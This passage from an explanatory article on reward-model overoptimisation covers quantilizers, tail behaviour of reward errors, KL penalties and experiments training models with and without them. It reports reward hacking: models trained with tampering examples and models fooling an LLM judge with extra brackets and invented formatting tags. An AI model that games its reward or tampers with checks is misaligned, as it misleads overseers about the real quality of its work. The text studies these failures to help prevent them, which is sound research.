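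This safety reduces the benefit of optimising. With bell-curve errors of the same size as the true value, a random choice from the top 1% has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 2.29 for the best of 1,000. With the heavy-tailed error, the average is only about 0.2. The cap prevents a quantilizer from concentrating on rare disasters, but it can't make a bad score informative. A 1% risk may also be far too high for a robot that makes 1,000 choices a day, since it would allow ten harmful ones. Raising *q* to 10% would lower the limit to one harmful choice a day, but the robot would then choose from a much more ordinary set of routes.

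### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some random tokens and some written by a language model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, although one set of random texts gave an ambiguous result. They then searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. The best one was so unlikely under the starting model that using it 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence from that model and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. These reward models seem to have light tails, though the search couldn't cover every possible text.

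Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. But Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors in real reward models depend on true value.

In their example, dependence alone ruins selection. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for very good and very bad answers, but for mediocre ones, with a true value between −1 and 1, it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A very good answer scores 8 only if its true value is 8, which happens less than once in 10¹⁵ answers. A mediocre answer with a true value of 1 scores 8 if the error is 7, which happens about once in 4,300 such answers. Nearly all the highest scorers are therefore mediocre, even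 though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more generally. If true value and error jointly follow bell curves, the average true value at a high score is roughly the score multiplied by

(*A* + *C*)/(*A* + *B* + 2*C*)

where *A* is the variance of true value, *B* is the variance of the error and *C* is their covariance, which is negative when errors tend to be larger for worse answers. As long as *A* is larger than *B*, the fraction is positive, so true value keeps rising with the score. With *A* at 1 and *B* at 0.5, the fraction is 0.67 when *C* is zero and 0.75 when *C* is −0.25, so a negative link between error and true value can even help. But if *A* is 1, *B* is 4 and *C* is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and raising the score lowers true value.

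They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error in which the largest errors occur mostly for answers with the lowest true value. True value starts at 1 on average and can't go below 0. Among answers that score more than 100, it averages about 0.0001 with one error tail and about 0.00000001 with a lighter one. A lighter tail is therefore not always safer, though it makes scores above 100 much rarer.

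These examples show that it is hard to evaluate a reward model by its tails alone. Designers would also need to know what kinds of answer it overrates, and they can learn this only by comparing its scores with those of a better judge. They can apply a KL penalty without knowing this, but how well the penalty works depends on which answers the reward model overrates.

### Poor starting points and limited gains

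How much it helps to keep a system close to its starting policy depends on how good that policy is. In the Countdown-Code experiments, a small share of examples containing tampering was enough to make a model prone to hacking. A KL penalty towards that model would have kept the system close to behaviour that already included tampering. Similarly, a robot that imitates couriers who cycle too fast along pavements will learn to do the same.

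Staying close also limits how much a system can improve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled answers whose true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve. They proved that a policy with a KL divergence of *K* nats from the starting policy can improve on it by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. The limit is 2 standard deviations at 2 nats and 4 at 8 nats, so doubling the possible gain takes four times the KL divergence.

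The amount of data used to train the proxy also limits how far the system can usefully move. In the same model, the largest useful KL grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. The system risks optimising the proxy's errors if it moves past this limit, but stopping earlier wastes some of the information in the data.

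Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a reward model of 70 billion weights instead of human raters. The best achievable gain grew about as slowly as they had predicted, though a slightly different formula fitted almost as well. They picked or reweighted answers that a model had already written, so the test doesn't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same rule.

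Developers can allow larger gains by periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty measures distance from the newer policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on a model that summarises Reddit posts. With these resets, a larger reward model scored the model's summaries higher than the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% when the reference policy stayed fixed. Three of the four models tested improved, and the fourth stayed about the same.

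But each time the starting point is moved, the link to the original behaviour weakens. In theory, the best policy after ten rounds is the same as with a fixed starting point and a penalty one tenth as strong. In practice, a weaker penalty with a fixed starting point didn't do as well, which suggests that the path of training matters as well as the distance from the original behaviour.

### Training without the penalty

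Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL term. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the usual reason, which is that a model has to move far from its starting behaviour when it learns to reason at length, so the restriction is unnecessary.

This explains why a KL penalty hinders training, but not why it is safe for the policy to move far from its starting behaviour. The developers dealt with that risk by using a rule that compares the final answer with the known one, instead of a learned reward model, which a policy might exploit. Their model got 50% on a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for their first attempt with a standard method. The report doesn't separate the effect of removing the KL term from that of their other changes.

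Ackermann and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They trained small Qwen models on school arithmetic, with either a rule or a language model judging the answers. The table gives accuracy on test problems:

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
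| Judge, 0.5 billion weights | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge, 1.5 billion weights | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Removing the KL penalty did no harm when the reward was rule-based, and it helped the smaller model. When a judge provided the reward, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without the penalty. Models had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's results come from single runs, but a difference of more than 50 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

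The gradient penalty in the last column steers training away from places where a small change in the weights would change the reward sharply, rather than keeping the model close to its start. It is based on the theory that hacks are often narrow peaks in the reward. It beat the KL penalty in all four cases, but Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward is high over a broad region around that answer.

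Other experiments also give mixed results. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that the KL term made little difference to performance when training a model with 1.7 billion weights on reasoning problems. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the KL term, and a penalty with β at only 0.0001 prevented this.

Most of these comparisons measure accuracy, which the reward already includes. They don't show what happened to wording, readability or other variables that the reward leaves out and a KL penalty would have helped keep stable. *DAPO* mentions that very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. The developers addressed this by changing how much each token counts in training.

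*UniGRPO* (2026) reports that when an image generator was trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour, its images developed unnatural, oversaturated textures. A standard KL penalty, strong enough to lower the training reward substantially, still allowed grid-like patterns to appear within 250 steps. The penalty kept the model close to its start by one measure of distance, but that measure gave too little weight to a change that viewers would notice.
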